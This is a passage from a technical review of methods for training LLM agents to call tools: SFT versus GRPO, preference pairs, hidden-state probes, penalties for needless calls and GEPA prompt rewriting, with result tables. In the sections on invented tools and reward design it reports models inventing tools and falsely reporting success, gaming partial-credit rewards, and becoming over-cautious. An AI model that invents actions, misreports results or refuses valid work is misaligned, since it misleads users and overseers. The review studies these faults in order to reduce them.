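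GRPO was best in 29 of the 54 settings where the training and test sets differ, SFT in 19 and the combination in 6. On average, GRPO beat SFT by less than one point. Eighteen of these settings used the training mixture, which includes examples from the dataset under test, so they are weak evidence about transfer. Without them, GRPO's average lead is about 1.4 points. With or without them, the differences in individual settings range from 34 points in favour of SFT to 29 in favour of GRPO.

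The choice of data therefore mattered at least as much as the method. SFT on the mixture was the safest option, averaging 82.5% on xLAM and staying within one to five points of the best specialised model on every dataset. A team with only one kind of example could do the same by adding public data that covers other calling patterns.

### Why two earlier studies favoured reinforcement learning

Two studies from 2025 had put reinforcement learning ahead of SFT. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained four older models on 4,000 examples, a quarter of which had randomised tool names. They then tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark for tool calls. These are the overall scores (%):

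| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4 | 40.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 36.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 44.1 |

GRPO clearly outperformed SFT on the Qwen models and matched it on Llama. At 7B, SFT made the model worse than it was before training. On a set of questions the model could research with a search tool, the same SFT cut its accuracy from 69.6% to 30.4%.

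*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap between GRPO and SFT. Both methods used the same 5,518 examples from ToolACE, and the resulting models were also tested on BFCL. GRPO scored 83.2%. SFT scored 82.7% when the examples included written reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and 81.5% when they contained only the calls.

That result barely conflicts with the Dialpad study. Zhang and colleagues trained on ToolACE and tested on BFCL, a different dataset, so they measured transfer. Laskar and colleagues also found GRPO slightly ahead on average in transfer tests. They found a clear lead for SFT only when the training and test examples came from the same dataset.

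The larger gap in Qian and colleagues' results is probably due in part to a weak form of SFT. Laskar and colleagues point out that neither earlier study systematically compared reinforcement learning with LoRA. In their own experiments at 4B, GRPO lost to LoRA on all three datasets but beat full fine-tuning on all three (e.g. 83.3% against 80.4% on xLAM). If they had used full fine-tuning as their only SFT baseline, they would have concluded that reinforcement learning was better at that size.

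Imitating another model's reasoning may also have hurt the SFT models. Qian and colleagues trained them to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as well as its calls, whereas the GRPO models could reason in their own way. They report that the SFT models copied phrases such as "but wait" without the thinking behind them. However, training on the same kind of reasoning slightly helped SFT in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

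The Dialpad study may have used a weak form of GRPO. Its reward gave partial credit: 0.2 for a readable format, up to 0.3 for the right tools and up to 0.5 for the right arguments. Zhang and colleagues' 7B model scored 82.6% with partial credit for format and tool names, and 84.8% with an all-or-nothing reward. They suspect that partial credit lets a model collect points for surface features of a call. The Dialpad prompt also did not ask for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues required their model to write out its reasoning before each call, and its score fell to 81.9% when they dropped that requirement.

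Researchers have not agreed on the best reward, since Qian and colleagues got better results from detailed partial credit. *MATCH* (2026), a later paper on training for tool use, lists several other designs, including penalties for unnecessary calls.

The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of training method. Zhang and colleagues give two scores for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same benchmark, 77.0% in one comparison and 67.5% in another, without explaining the difference. A change of prompt or call format could account for it. This 9.5-point gap is about five times as large as the one between GRPO and plain SFT.

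In all three studies, SFT followed by GRPO brought no reliable benefit over GRPO alone. Zhang and colleagues found that both scored 83.2% with the same amount of data. Qian and colleagues trained a 7B model that scored 58.4% with GRPO alone but 39.3% when they began with SFT on 400 examples.

Qian and colleagues chose 400 examples because that was enough to teach the call format. For the 1.5B model, SFT on 400 examples raised the BFCL score from 19.4% to 40.2%, while using 4,000 raised it to only 40.7%. This fits the prediction that SFT needs few examples to fix format, although the score measures more than format.

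Starting with SFT helps more when the model can hardly write a tool call, because GRPO needs some successful attempts to learn from. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a study of chemistry tools, found that reinforcement learning alone was slow to teach the format, and that a short round of SFT helped at least as much as the reinforcement learning did.

The SFT data affects what an agent retains after reinforcement learning. *PRIOR* (2026) compared three SFT datasets of similar total length whose examples contained few, a moderate number or many tool calls. After identical reinforcement learning, the three models reached similar training accuracy. The model trained on few calls per example used tools more often than before, while the one trained on many almost stopped using them. The datasets also differed in how much reasoning came before each call, and selecting examples by the amount of that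 reasoning improved accuracy after reinforcement learning. An agent can therefore lose a habit it learned in SFT if the later reward counts only the final answer and attempts without tools succeed just as often.

### Faults across a whole task

Most of these tests score one reply at a time. An early experiment used preference pairs to improve an agent's choices over a whole task.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, used records of ChatGPT searching for a solution by trying a step and, if it failed, going back to try another. Earlier training on these records had used only the successful paths. Chen and colleagues paired each successful step with a failed one from the same point in the task. They trained LLaMA-2-7B with SFT and then with DPO on 8,202 such pairs.

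The pass rate rose from 53% after SFT to 65% after DPO, and the average number of steps fell from 32.1 to 22.6. Three other base models improved in the same way. This agrees with the prediction that training on pairs which differ only in the next step improves the choice of step. But a run passed if the agent gave a final answer without words such as "sorry", whether or not the answer was right. When ChatGPT judged the solutions against reference ones, the win rate rose only from 61% to 65%. Some of the gain may also come from the extra training, since the comparison model stopped after SFT.

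A more recent experiment, reported in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues, 2026), counted the faults directly. To build the training data, a program assembled a sequence of tool calls, ran it, and kept it only if every call worked. A language model then wrote a user request that the sequence would answer. This order avoids training on requests that the tools can't fulfil.

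They trained Qwen3.5 models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on 1,000 of these examples with SFT and LoRA. They then tested the models on 200 new tasks in finance, research planning, supply chains and music, with at most eight turns per task. They also ran the untrained models with and without reasoning, which is text the model writes to itself before it acts.

| Model | Calls per task | Calls to invented tools | Malformed calls | Tasks with an answer |
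|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no reasoning | 7.11 | 18.05% | 0.45% | 21.0% |
| 4B, reasoning | 6.37 | 3.19% | 2.58% | 41.0% |
| 4B, reasoning and SFT | 5.33 | 0.23% | 0% | 59.5% |
| 9B, no reasoning | 6.80 | 17.25% | 1.56% | 25.0% |
| 9B, reasoning | 5.52 | 0.08% | 0% | 53.5% |
| 9B, reasoning and SFT | 4.04 | 0.07% | 0% | 86.0% |

Turning on reasoning, without any training, eliminated most calls to invented tools. At 9B, it removed practically all of them and all the malformed calls, so training had almost no such errors left to fix. Comparing the trained 9B model with the version that didn't reason would credit SFT with an improvement that a team can get just by turning on reasoning. SFT did help at 4B, where it cut calls to invented tools from 3.19% to 0.23% of all calls and eliminated malformed calls, which reasoning had, if anything, made more common.

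SFT also reduced the number of calls per task, by about one at 4B and one and a half at 9B. At 9B, the order of calls moved closer to the reference solutions (from 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 is identical), which suggests that many of the dropped calls were unnecessary. Making fewer calls may also help explain why the trained models finished more tasks, since an agent that uses all eight turns on tools never answers.

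These gains depended on leaving the reasoning text out of the SFT loss. When Ouajdi and colleagues trained the 9B model to reproduce the reasoning too, its calls stayed almost free of errors, but it made 6.68 calls per task and answered only 17.5% of the tasks, far fewer than before training. The reasoning may have been a poor guide to choosing the next call, because a language model had written it afterwards to justify calls already in the record.

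Valid calls did not guarantee correct answers. The best trained model got fewer than 10% of the numbers in the reference answers right, up from about 6% with reasoning alone. The measure is strict because the numbers must appear in the same order as in the reference. Even so, most of the improvement was in completing tasks and avoiding invalid calls.

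## Experiments on deciding whether a tool is needed

An agent may overuse tools by calling one when it could have answered without it. It may also call an irrelevant or invented tool when none fits the request. Most experiments on these faults use open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Measuring when a tool is needed

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to study overuse. It has 18 environments, each with its own tasks and simulated tools, and they cover three reasons why a model might need a tool:

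| Reason | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation may be too large | 20 + 20 | Multiply an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one |
| The model may not have the fact | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of a treaty that the researchers made up |
| The procedure may have too many steps | The output of `print(2+3)` | The output of a program that loops 20 times |

Each reason has five single-step environments and one with a chain of three dependent steps. Tasks are easy, medium or hard, with 1,080 for training and 2,700 for testing.

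Whether a task needs a tool depends on the model, so Sun and colleagues first ran each model without tools. They labelled the tool necessary for that model and task if the answer was wrong, and unnecessary if it was right. Qwen3-1.7B solved 37% of the easy test tasks without tools, while Qwen3-32B solved 83%. Averaged over six models, the success rate without tools was 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones.

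*ToolVision* (2026), a study of image-handling tools, points out that a wrong answer without a tool doesn't prove that the tool would have helped. This matters less in When2Tool, whose simulated tools return exact results. A bigger limit is that the labels fit only part of the refund agent's work. They suit lookups and calculations, but the shop requires the agent to call `check_policy` even if the model could recall the policy, and a written answer can't replace a call to `issue_refund`.

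### When a prompt discourages tool use

With a standard prompt, the models called tools by default. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of them without tools.

Sun and colleagues then told the models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly. This reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. For every 100 calls saved, the six models lost an average of 11.3 correct answers on easy tasks and 31.5 on hard ones. A milder instruction, to use tools only if necessary, saved just 0.06 calls per task.

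Asking the model to reason first about whether it needed a tool helped in some cases. On Qwen3-14B, this reduced the cost per saved call on easy tasks from 14.9 to 6.6, but on hard tasks it was still 34.7. Given the same instruction, both Llama models described the calls they were going to make but wrote almost no valid ones, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

### A signal in the hidden states

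As a model reads its input, each layer turns the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. Sun and colleagues tested whether these numbers indicate the need for a tool before the model has written anything. They took the hidden states at the last token of the input, from all layers, and trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $h$ contains the hidden states, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the model needs a tool. Fitting the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ to 900 labelled tasks took seconds on an ordinary processor.

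On 2,250 new single-step tasks, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random task that needs a tool higher than a random task that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

The probe can then steer the agent. If $p$ is below a chosen threshold, the program begins the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it begins the reply with a statement that the model needs a tool. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite of what it was given. A team can raise the threshold to save more calls, but the agent will make more mistakes.

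The table gives each model's accuracy (%) on the single-step tasks, with the change in the number of calls in brackets. The probe's threshold is 0.5.

| Model | Standard prompt | "Use sparingly" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2 | 70.2 (about −40%) | 88.3 (−21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 | 70.7 (−77%) | 88.5 (−38%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7 | 77.3 (−54%) | 92.4 (−45%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1 | 93.3 (−20%) | 90.1 (−52%) |
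| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 81.4 (−23%) | 69.7 (−36%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 84.2 (−22%) | 88.3 (−34%) |

On average, the probe cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, but the effect on accuracy varied widely by model. Accuracy fell by nearly ten points on Llama-3.1-8B and rose by five on Llama-3.3-70B. The prompt's results varied just as much. It seriously hurt the three smaller Qwen models, hardly affected Qwen3-32B and slightly improved both Llama models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt is a better choice than the probe.

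The probe predicted tool need well on Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC 0.93), but the steering failed because the model often did not follow the opening sentence. When Sun and colleagues forced the format of the reply instead, accuracy recovered to 79.9% at the lowest threshold, but the model made only 4% fewer tool calls than with the standard prompt.

The prompt hurt the small Qwen models partly because it cut too many calls. But on Qwen3-14B, the probe did better even with a similar number of calls. With its threshold raised to 0.7, the probe scored 85.8% with 907 calls, while the prompt scored 77.3% with 1,020.

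Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states already indicate when a tool is needed, but that the models fail to act on this information. The probe may instead be partly detecting surface signs of difficulty, such as very long numbers or unfamiliar names. For Qwen3-4B, they trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a threshold of 0.7, it gave 82.2% accuracy, against 84.8% for the original probe with about the same number of tool calls. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues. The original Qwen3-4B probe was also less accurate on six sets of ordinary factual questions, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80 without retraining.

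### Fine-tuning on the same labels

Sun and colleagues also trained three models with SFT, using the same labels. When a model had solved a task without tools, the training example was its own direct answer. When it had failed, the example was its own run with tools. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 89.2 | 0.941 |
| SFT, 900 examples | 91.3 | 0.951 |
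| SFT, 6,000 examples | 90.0 | 0.998 |
| LoRA, 6,000 examples | 89.6 | 0.937 |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 88.5 | 0.582 |

SFT improved the answers slightly and barely changed the number of tool calls. More examples did not help. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, as its accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.7% and it made 2% more calls. Only Qwen3-1.7B learned to make fewer calls. It made 18% fewer, and its accuracy rose from 88.2% to 91.0%.

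This failure is surprising because the training examples showed whether to use a tool or answer directly. Qwen3-4B could solve about half of the training tasks without tools, so about half of its examples should have been direct answers. A model that had learned the pattern would have answered roughly half of the test tasks without tools.

One possible cause is that the decision to call a tool is a small part of a 40-token call, so it gets little weight in the SFT loss. Another is how the examples were built. The direct answers came from runs without tools, and if their training prompts also listed no tools, the model could have learned to answer directly only when it had none. Sun and colleagues note that their results apply to these training recipes and do not rule out stronger objectives or other settings.

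### Reasoning training and invented tools

Overusing tools wastes calls, but inventing one can mislead a customer. If someone asks the refund agent to change a delivery address, which none of its tools can do, the agent might write a call to `change_address` and report that the parcel is on its way to the new address.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured this fault with 296 tools and two requests for each. In one test, the user names a tool that the model doesn't have, and the model has no other tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The model can't fulfil either request, so the correct response is to say so. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the replies. It counted any claim to have used the missing tool as an error, and any direct answer too, since the model had no way to know the answer.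 The error rate therefore includes invented facts as well as invented calls.

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on artificial tool-use tasks, with and without requiring it to write out its reasoning before each call. The last column shows the average reward on similar new tasks, which measures how well the model uses tools when it has the right ones.

| Model | Errors with no tool (%) | Errors with an irrelevant tool (%) | Task reward |
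|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| GRPO without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| GRPO with reasoning, then a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| GRPO with reasoning, then DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Training with reasoning doubled the task reward and almost eliminated the model's ability to decline. GRPO on school mathematics raised both error rates even though it involved no tools. Yin and colleagues blame the reasoning step more than reinforcement learning itself, because the version without reasoning did much less harm. However, that version also learned much less, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would still do less harm at equal skill.

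The effect is smaller in larger models. The ordinary version of Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, made errors in 1.0% of the tests without tools and 15.5% of those with an irrelevant tool. The reasoning version made errors in 4.4% and 21.3%.

These results seem to contradict the experiment by Ouajdi and colleagues, in which turning on reasoning removed most calls to invented tools. The different tasks probably explain this. The models in Ouajdi's experiment had suitable tools, and reasoning could help them find the right one. Yin and colleagues tested requests that no tool could fulfil, where a habit of working towards an answer does harm.

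Warning the model in the prompt not to use tools it had not been given had almost no effect on errors or reward, but the warning was a single sentence and did not tell the model what to do instead. DPO cut the error rate in the test without tools by 34 points, but it also removed about half of the reward that GRPO had added. The resulting model was better at tool tasks than the original Qwen model but worse at declining.

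### Calling, asking or declining

A good agent also needs to ask for missing information. If the customer with the leaking kettle gives no order number, the refund agent should ask for it rather than guess one or refuse to help.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, used 3,652 questions to test how well models decide whether a tool is needed. Each question has four possible responses: a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that the model can't answer, and a made-up direct answer. The model's choice is the response to which it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length.

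Ross and colleagues trained two Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in three ways. The baseline was SFT on existing tool-use data. The second version added When2Call examples to that data. The third trained the baseline further on preference pairs, using reward-aware preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. The last two columns come from BFCL.

| Model and training | Right choice (%) | Calls when no tools exist (%) | Correct calls, BFCL (%) | Irrelevant tools left alone, BFCL (%) |
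|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, baseline | 47.8 | 16 | 57.9 | 41.1 |
| 4B, SFT with new examples | 67.8 | 4.3 | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| 4B, preference pairs | 69.1 | 1.9 | 54.0 | 77.4 |
| 8B, baseline | 49.1 | 19 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| 8B, SFT with new examples | 68.2 | 7.0 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| 8B, preference pairs | 70.0 | 1.2 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

SFT produced most of the improvement in choosing a response, but it also made both models too cautious, and they made fewer correct tool calls. Preference training avoided this in the 8B model and reduced it in the 4B model. Its advantage over SFT was larger when the models wrote their own replies and GPT-4 Turbo classified them. On a 0–100 scale that weights each kind of response equally, the 4B model scored 48.6 after SFT and 64.3 after preference training, and the 8B model scored 57.1 and 66.1.

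The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The preference data had a higher share of questions where a tool call was correct, and some of the preference-trained models' advantage may come from this better balance of examples. Half of the preference pairs also taught the model to write better calls, and the preference-trained models went through an extra stage of training.

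### Designing preference pairs

In preference training, if every preferred output declines and every rejected one calls a tool, the model can lower its loss by refusing everything. Yin and colleagues therefore used two kinds of pair. When the tool was missing, the preferred reply said so and the rejected one made up the tool and its result. When the tool was available, the preferred reply called it and the rejected one refused. Their model still lost some of its skill, so using both kinds of pair reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

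Preference pairs can also be used to reduce tool overuse. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, studied models that solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. They sampled many attempts at the same problem and preferred correct attempts with few calls, such as zero or one, to those with many. After DPO on these pairs, Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls and ReTool-32B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning to use Python, made 82.8% fewer. Accuracy rose by about one point for Qwen3-8B and three for ReTool-32B.

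Applied to the refund agent, these designs would give pairs like the following:

| Situation | Preferred | Rejected | Design from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool can change a delivery address | Say so | Invent `change_address` and report success | Yin and colleagues |
| The policy allows a refund and the customer has agreed | Call `issue_refund` | Refuse to help | Yin and colleagues |
| The customer gives no order number | Ask for it | Call `get_order` with a made-up number | Ross and colleagues |
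| The customer is owed two refunds | Make both calls | Make only one | Ross and colleagues |
| The order record is already in the input | Go straight to `check_policy` | Call `get_order` first | Zeng and colleagues |

For the last pair, preferring the shortest successful run would also favour runs that skipped `check_policy` and happened to refund the right amount. The shop would have to remove runs that broke its rules before comparing the number of calls.

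### Rewarding fewer calls

Reinforcement learning often makes overuse worse. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a needless call carries no penalty, and any call that even slightly improves the chance of success raises the expected reward. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its tool calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

Training then continued with a penalty of 0.05 for each tool call in a correct attempt. Across three mathematics tests, the 7B model made 1.7 calls per problem instead of 5.1, and its accuracy fell by about one point. A 32B model made 1.1 calls instead of 2.8, and its accuracy rose by about one point.

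However, agents do not always learn to overuse tools. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that agents for visual tasks almost stopped using tools during standard reinforcement learning, while their accuracy improved. Training that favours whichever habit leads to more correct answers could explain both overuse and this decline.

A fixed penalty has the same weakness as the instruction to use tools sparingly, because it applies equally to calls that the model needs. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, made the penalty depend on the difficulty of the question. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, at least two of them without tools. The reward $R$ of an attempt then becomes

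$$\tilde{R} = \bigl[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c-c_{\min})}\bigr]\,R$$

where $d$ is the share of attempts that failed, $c$ is the number of calls in this attempt and $c_{\min}$ is the smallest number in any correct one. The constant $\beta$, which was 1 in the main experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct attempt used one call more than necessary. If 15 of the 16 attempts were correct, it keeps 41% of its reward. If only two were correct, it keeps 92%.

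Compared with plain GRPO, this method cut tool calls by 18% to 25% and raised average scores by 7% to 10% on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the Qwen models, nearly all of the reduction was in searches for facts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B answered 90.2% correctly without tools. After this training it scored 92.0% but still made about one call per problem, so it had learned to make fewer calls without learning to recognise problems it could solve alone.

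Other designs show the model more directly which calls to drop. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), another model judges whether each call was necessary, and each unnecessary call lowers the reward. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalises only calls beyond the number in a reference solution and gives full reward for making no call when none is right. The second method would suit the refund agent, because the reference solution can include every lookup that the shop's rules require.

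### Whether SFT's objective is to blame

Fine-tuning can clearly change a model's decision to call a tool, since preference pairs and penalties both did so. It is harder to tell whether SFT failed on When2Tool because of its objective or its examples.

Luo and colleagues found that the effect of SFT on tool use depends heavily on the training examples. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on its own correct answers and measured how often it used a tool on TriviaQA. Before training, it used one on 14.5% of questions. Training only on correct answers that had used tools raised the rate to 67.0% and lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 65.9%. Training on all correct answers, with or without tools, lowered the rate to 6.6% and kept accuracy at about 76%. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, the model trained on all correct answers still used tools on 34.7% of questions, close to the 36.2% before training.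 This training therefore removed tool calls mainly on questions the model could answer without them, which SFT failed to do on When2Tool.

Luo and colleagues also tried DPO, a preference objective, with pairs in which the output with tools was always preferred, but the rate on TriviaQA rose only to between 15.7% and 18.1%.

SFT is still limited by its objective, which never shows the model a wrong choice to avoid. This may be why SFT made the *When2Call* models too cautious, while training that included wrong choices did less harm to their correct calls. But the training examples explain at least as much of the difference between these studies, none of which changed the objective while keeping the examples the same. A team whose SFT model still makes needless calls should first check whether its training data includes direct answers given while tools were available. If it does, preference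 pairs or a penalty for needless calls are the more promising next step.

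## Comparisons of training with better prompts and enforced formats

Most of the training experiments used a short, standard prompt for the untrained model, so they can't show whether a few more lines of instructions would have fixed the same faults. Liu, Qian and colleagues tested this in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), using the multi-turn part of BFCL, in which one conversation contains several requests.

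Qwen3-4B scored 22.7% with the benchmark's default system prompt. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the prompt by hand and added four instructions, shortened here:

1. Stop and summarise once a call has met the request. If no tool fits, say so, and if details are missing, ask for them.
2. Check the tool's description, required fields and types before each call.
3. Split a complex request into steps, return only the first, and never make up values.
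4. After an error, use the tool's reply to work out what went wrong, then try again.

The new prompt raised the BFCL score by 14.5 points, to 37.2%. Training with GRPO on about 2,600 multi-turn examples added another 2.2 points, bringing it to 39.4%. Scores varied by about a point between runs, so chance could explain a good part of the gain from training. Training alone might have recovered many of the 14.5 points, but Liu and colleagues give no BFCL score for the trained model with the default prompt.

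They also checked whether the new prompt helped only because it was longer, with one run of each version:

| System prompt | Average input tokens | Multi-turn score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 | 22.9 |
| Default, repeated once | 452 | 23.6 |
| Instructions 1 and 2 only | 302 | 36.0 |
| All four instructions | 448 | 37.5 |

Prompt length made almost no difference, and the first two instructions came with most of the gain. But the new prompt also changed the call format from a bracketed list that looks like Python code to JSON between tags, as in Qwen's own template. Some of the gain may come from using a format that the model learned in training. Repeating the default prompt doesn't rule this out, because that keeps the old format.

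Training helped more on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, but only on the second attempt. With the default prompt, the first trained model scored 66.0%, barely above the untrained model's 65.4%. Liu and colleagues trained again from scratch on 6,000 examples and reached 77.5%. The new model was also better at recognising requests that no available tool could meet (92% against 74%), and its scores on general knowledge tests did not fall. They did not try a stronger prompt on ACEBench, so it is unclear how much of this gain needed training.

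### Templates, random seeds and poor training data

How a program presents the conversation history to a model can matter more than training. A model's native chat template marks each earlier message with its role, such as user or assistant. Some researchers, including Qian and colleagues in *ToolRL*, instead paste the whole history into a single user message. The information is the same, but three Qwen models scored 6 to 8 points higher on multi-turn tasks with the native template. Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the history added up to 5 points for the Qwen3 models.

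Liu and colleagues also ran five models with ten random seeds each. A seed fixes the random draws used to generate a model's output. Single-turn scores were stable across seeds, but multi-turn scores differed by up to about 3 points. A gain of 2 or 3 points in a single multi-turn run is therefore weak evidence for any method.

Training can also make an agent worse. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 700 multi-turn examples from public datasets, its multi-turn score fell from 22.7% to 15.9%. Training on 700 single-turn examples instead lowered it only to 20.2%. Both runs used reinforcement learning, so they aren't direct evidence about SFT.

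Liu and colleagues suspect that the recorded conversations contain mistakes that accumulate over several turns. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length, because they removed the easiest examples only from the single-turn set and used different rewards in the two runs. The 700 conversations also had little in common with the benchmark's tasks, while the 2,600 examples in the more successful run were somewhat closer to those tasks and more carefully filtered.

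### Automatic prompt rewriting with GEPA

GRPO reduces each attempt to a single number. In Liu and colleagues' training runs, only about 20% of the prompts produced attempts with different rewards, and the model learned nothing from the others. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that the text of an attempt contains much more information, including the reasoning, the tool results and any error messages. Their method, also called GEPA, uses this text to improve the prompt and leaves the weights alone. It works as follows:

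1. Divide the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. Score the original prompt on every selection task and put it in a pool.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool. GEPA considers only prompts that have the best score on at least one selection task, and drops any that another prompt equals or beats throughout. It then picks one at random, favouring prompts that lead on many tasks.
3. Run the system with this prompt on a small batch of feedback tasks. Record the reasoning, tool calls, scores and any comments from the scoring program.
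4. Give the prompt and these records to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a new version. In a system with several prompts, it rewrites one at a time.
5. Run the new version on the same batch. If the score improves, test it on all the selection tasks and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget of attempts runs out, then keep the prompt with the best average score on the selection tasks.

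Step 2 of GEPA keeps prompts that are weak on average but handle one kind of task unusually well. On four benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the current best prompt.

For the refund agent, the records would show the model calling `get_order` when it already had the order. The language model could then add an instruction about this mistake, much as a developer would.

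Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 attempts for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original (%) | GRPO (%) | GEPA (%) | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench, following instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
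| PUPA, answering without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math, mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA outperformed training on five of the six benchmarks and used about a sixth as many attempts on average. Its prompts for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points when reused unchanged, whereas a team can't move trained weights to a different model.

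These tasks only partly resemble an agent's work. In HotpotQA and HoVer, a fixed program decides when to search, so the model never chooses between tools or decides whether to use one. GRPO also improved the HotpotQA score by only one point, which suggests that the training may not have worked well. A poor training run would bias the comparison towards GEPA, just as a short prompt biases such comparisons towards training.

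### Later tests of GEPA

Tests on tool-calling agents have had mixed results. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a second model reviews each tool call before it runs, and GEPA rewrote the reviewer's prompt, lengthening it from 358 to 1,599 tokens. On BFCL, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% when a suitable tool existed and from 87.6% to 90.4% when none did.

*Simplicity is Enough* (2026) tested two prompt optimisers, GEPA and ReAPO, on five business agents. For an agent that answers product questions, GEPA's prompt scored 10.4 points below the original, while ReAPO's scored 8.9 points above it. Neither method improved an agent that sorts customer support requests. Changes to that agent's prompt kept disrupting its tool-calling loop, so both methods reverted to the original prompt.

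A prompt can also overfit its training tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after a first group of tasks and to 195 after a second. Much of the new text was lessons from particular tasks, and what GEPA had learned from the first group hurt performance later. Teams that rewrite prompts automatically therefore need fresh test tasks as much as teams that train weights do.

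Agrawal also worked on a follow-up that is more favourable to training. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) write that prompt optimisation alone usually can't match the gains from changing the weights. They alternated prompt optimisation with weight updates on Qwen3-8B. GEPA wrote several prompts, reinforcement learning updated the weights while the model used those prompts, and GEPA then revised the prompts for the updated model.

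The combination had a higher estimated plateau than reinforcement learning alone on all three tasks: 47.4% versus 43.0% on predicting a program's output, 49.2% versus 46.4% on mathematics, and 25.0% versus 17.3% on a hard version of HoVer. At equal scores, its weight changes had also shifted the model's behaviour less from the original, with up to 70% lower KL divergence.

The combined training made it easier for the model to learn another task afterward. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model could not learn HoVer in a second round of training, and its accuracy fell to about zero. After the combined training, it learned HoVer nearly as well as an untrained model did, probably because the prompts held some of the task-specific instructions, so less had to be stored in the weights.

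The finding that GEPA beat GRPO and this later result may both be correct. Rewriting a prompt can bring large gains from a few thousand attempts, and training may overtake it when a team can continue for longer.

### Optimising the prompt before training

BetterTogether, an earlier method from *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024), also combines the two. It first searches for good worked examples to put in the prompt. It then runs the model with that prompt, fine-tunes the model on its own correct outputs, and searches for examples again. Some versions leave out a step or change the order.

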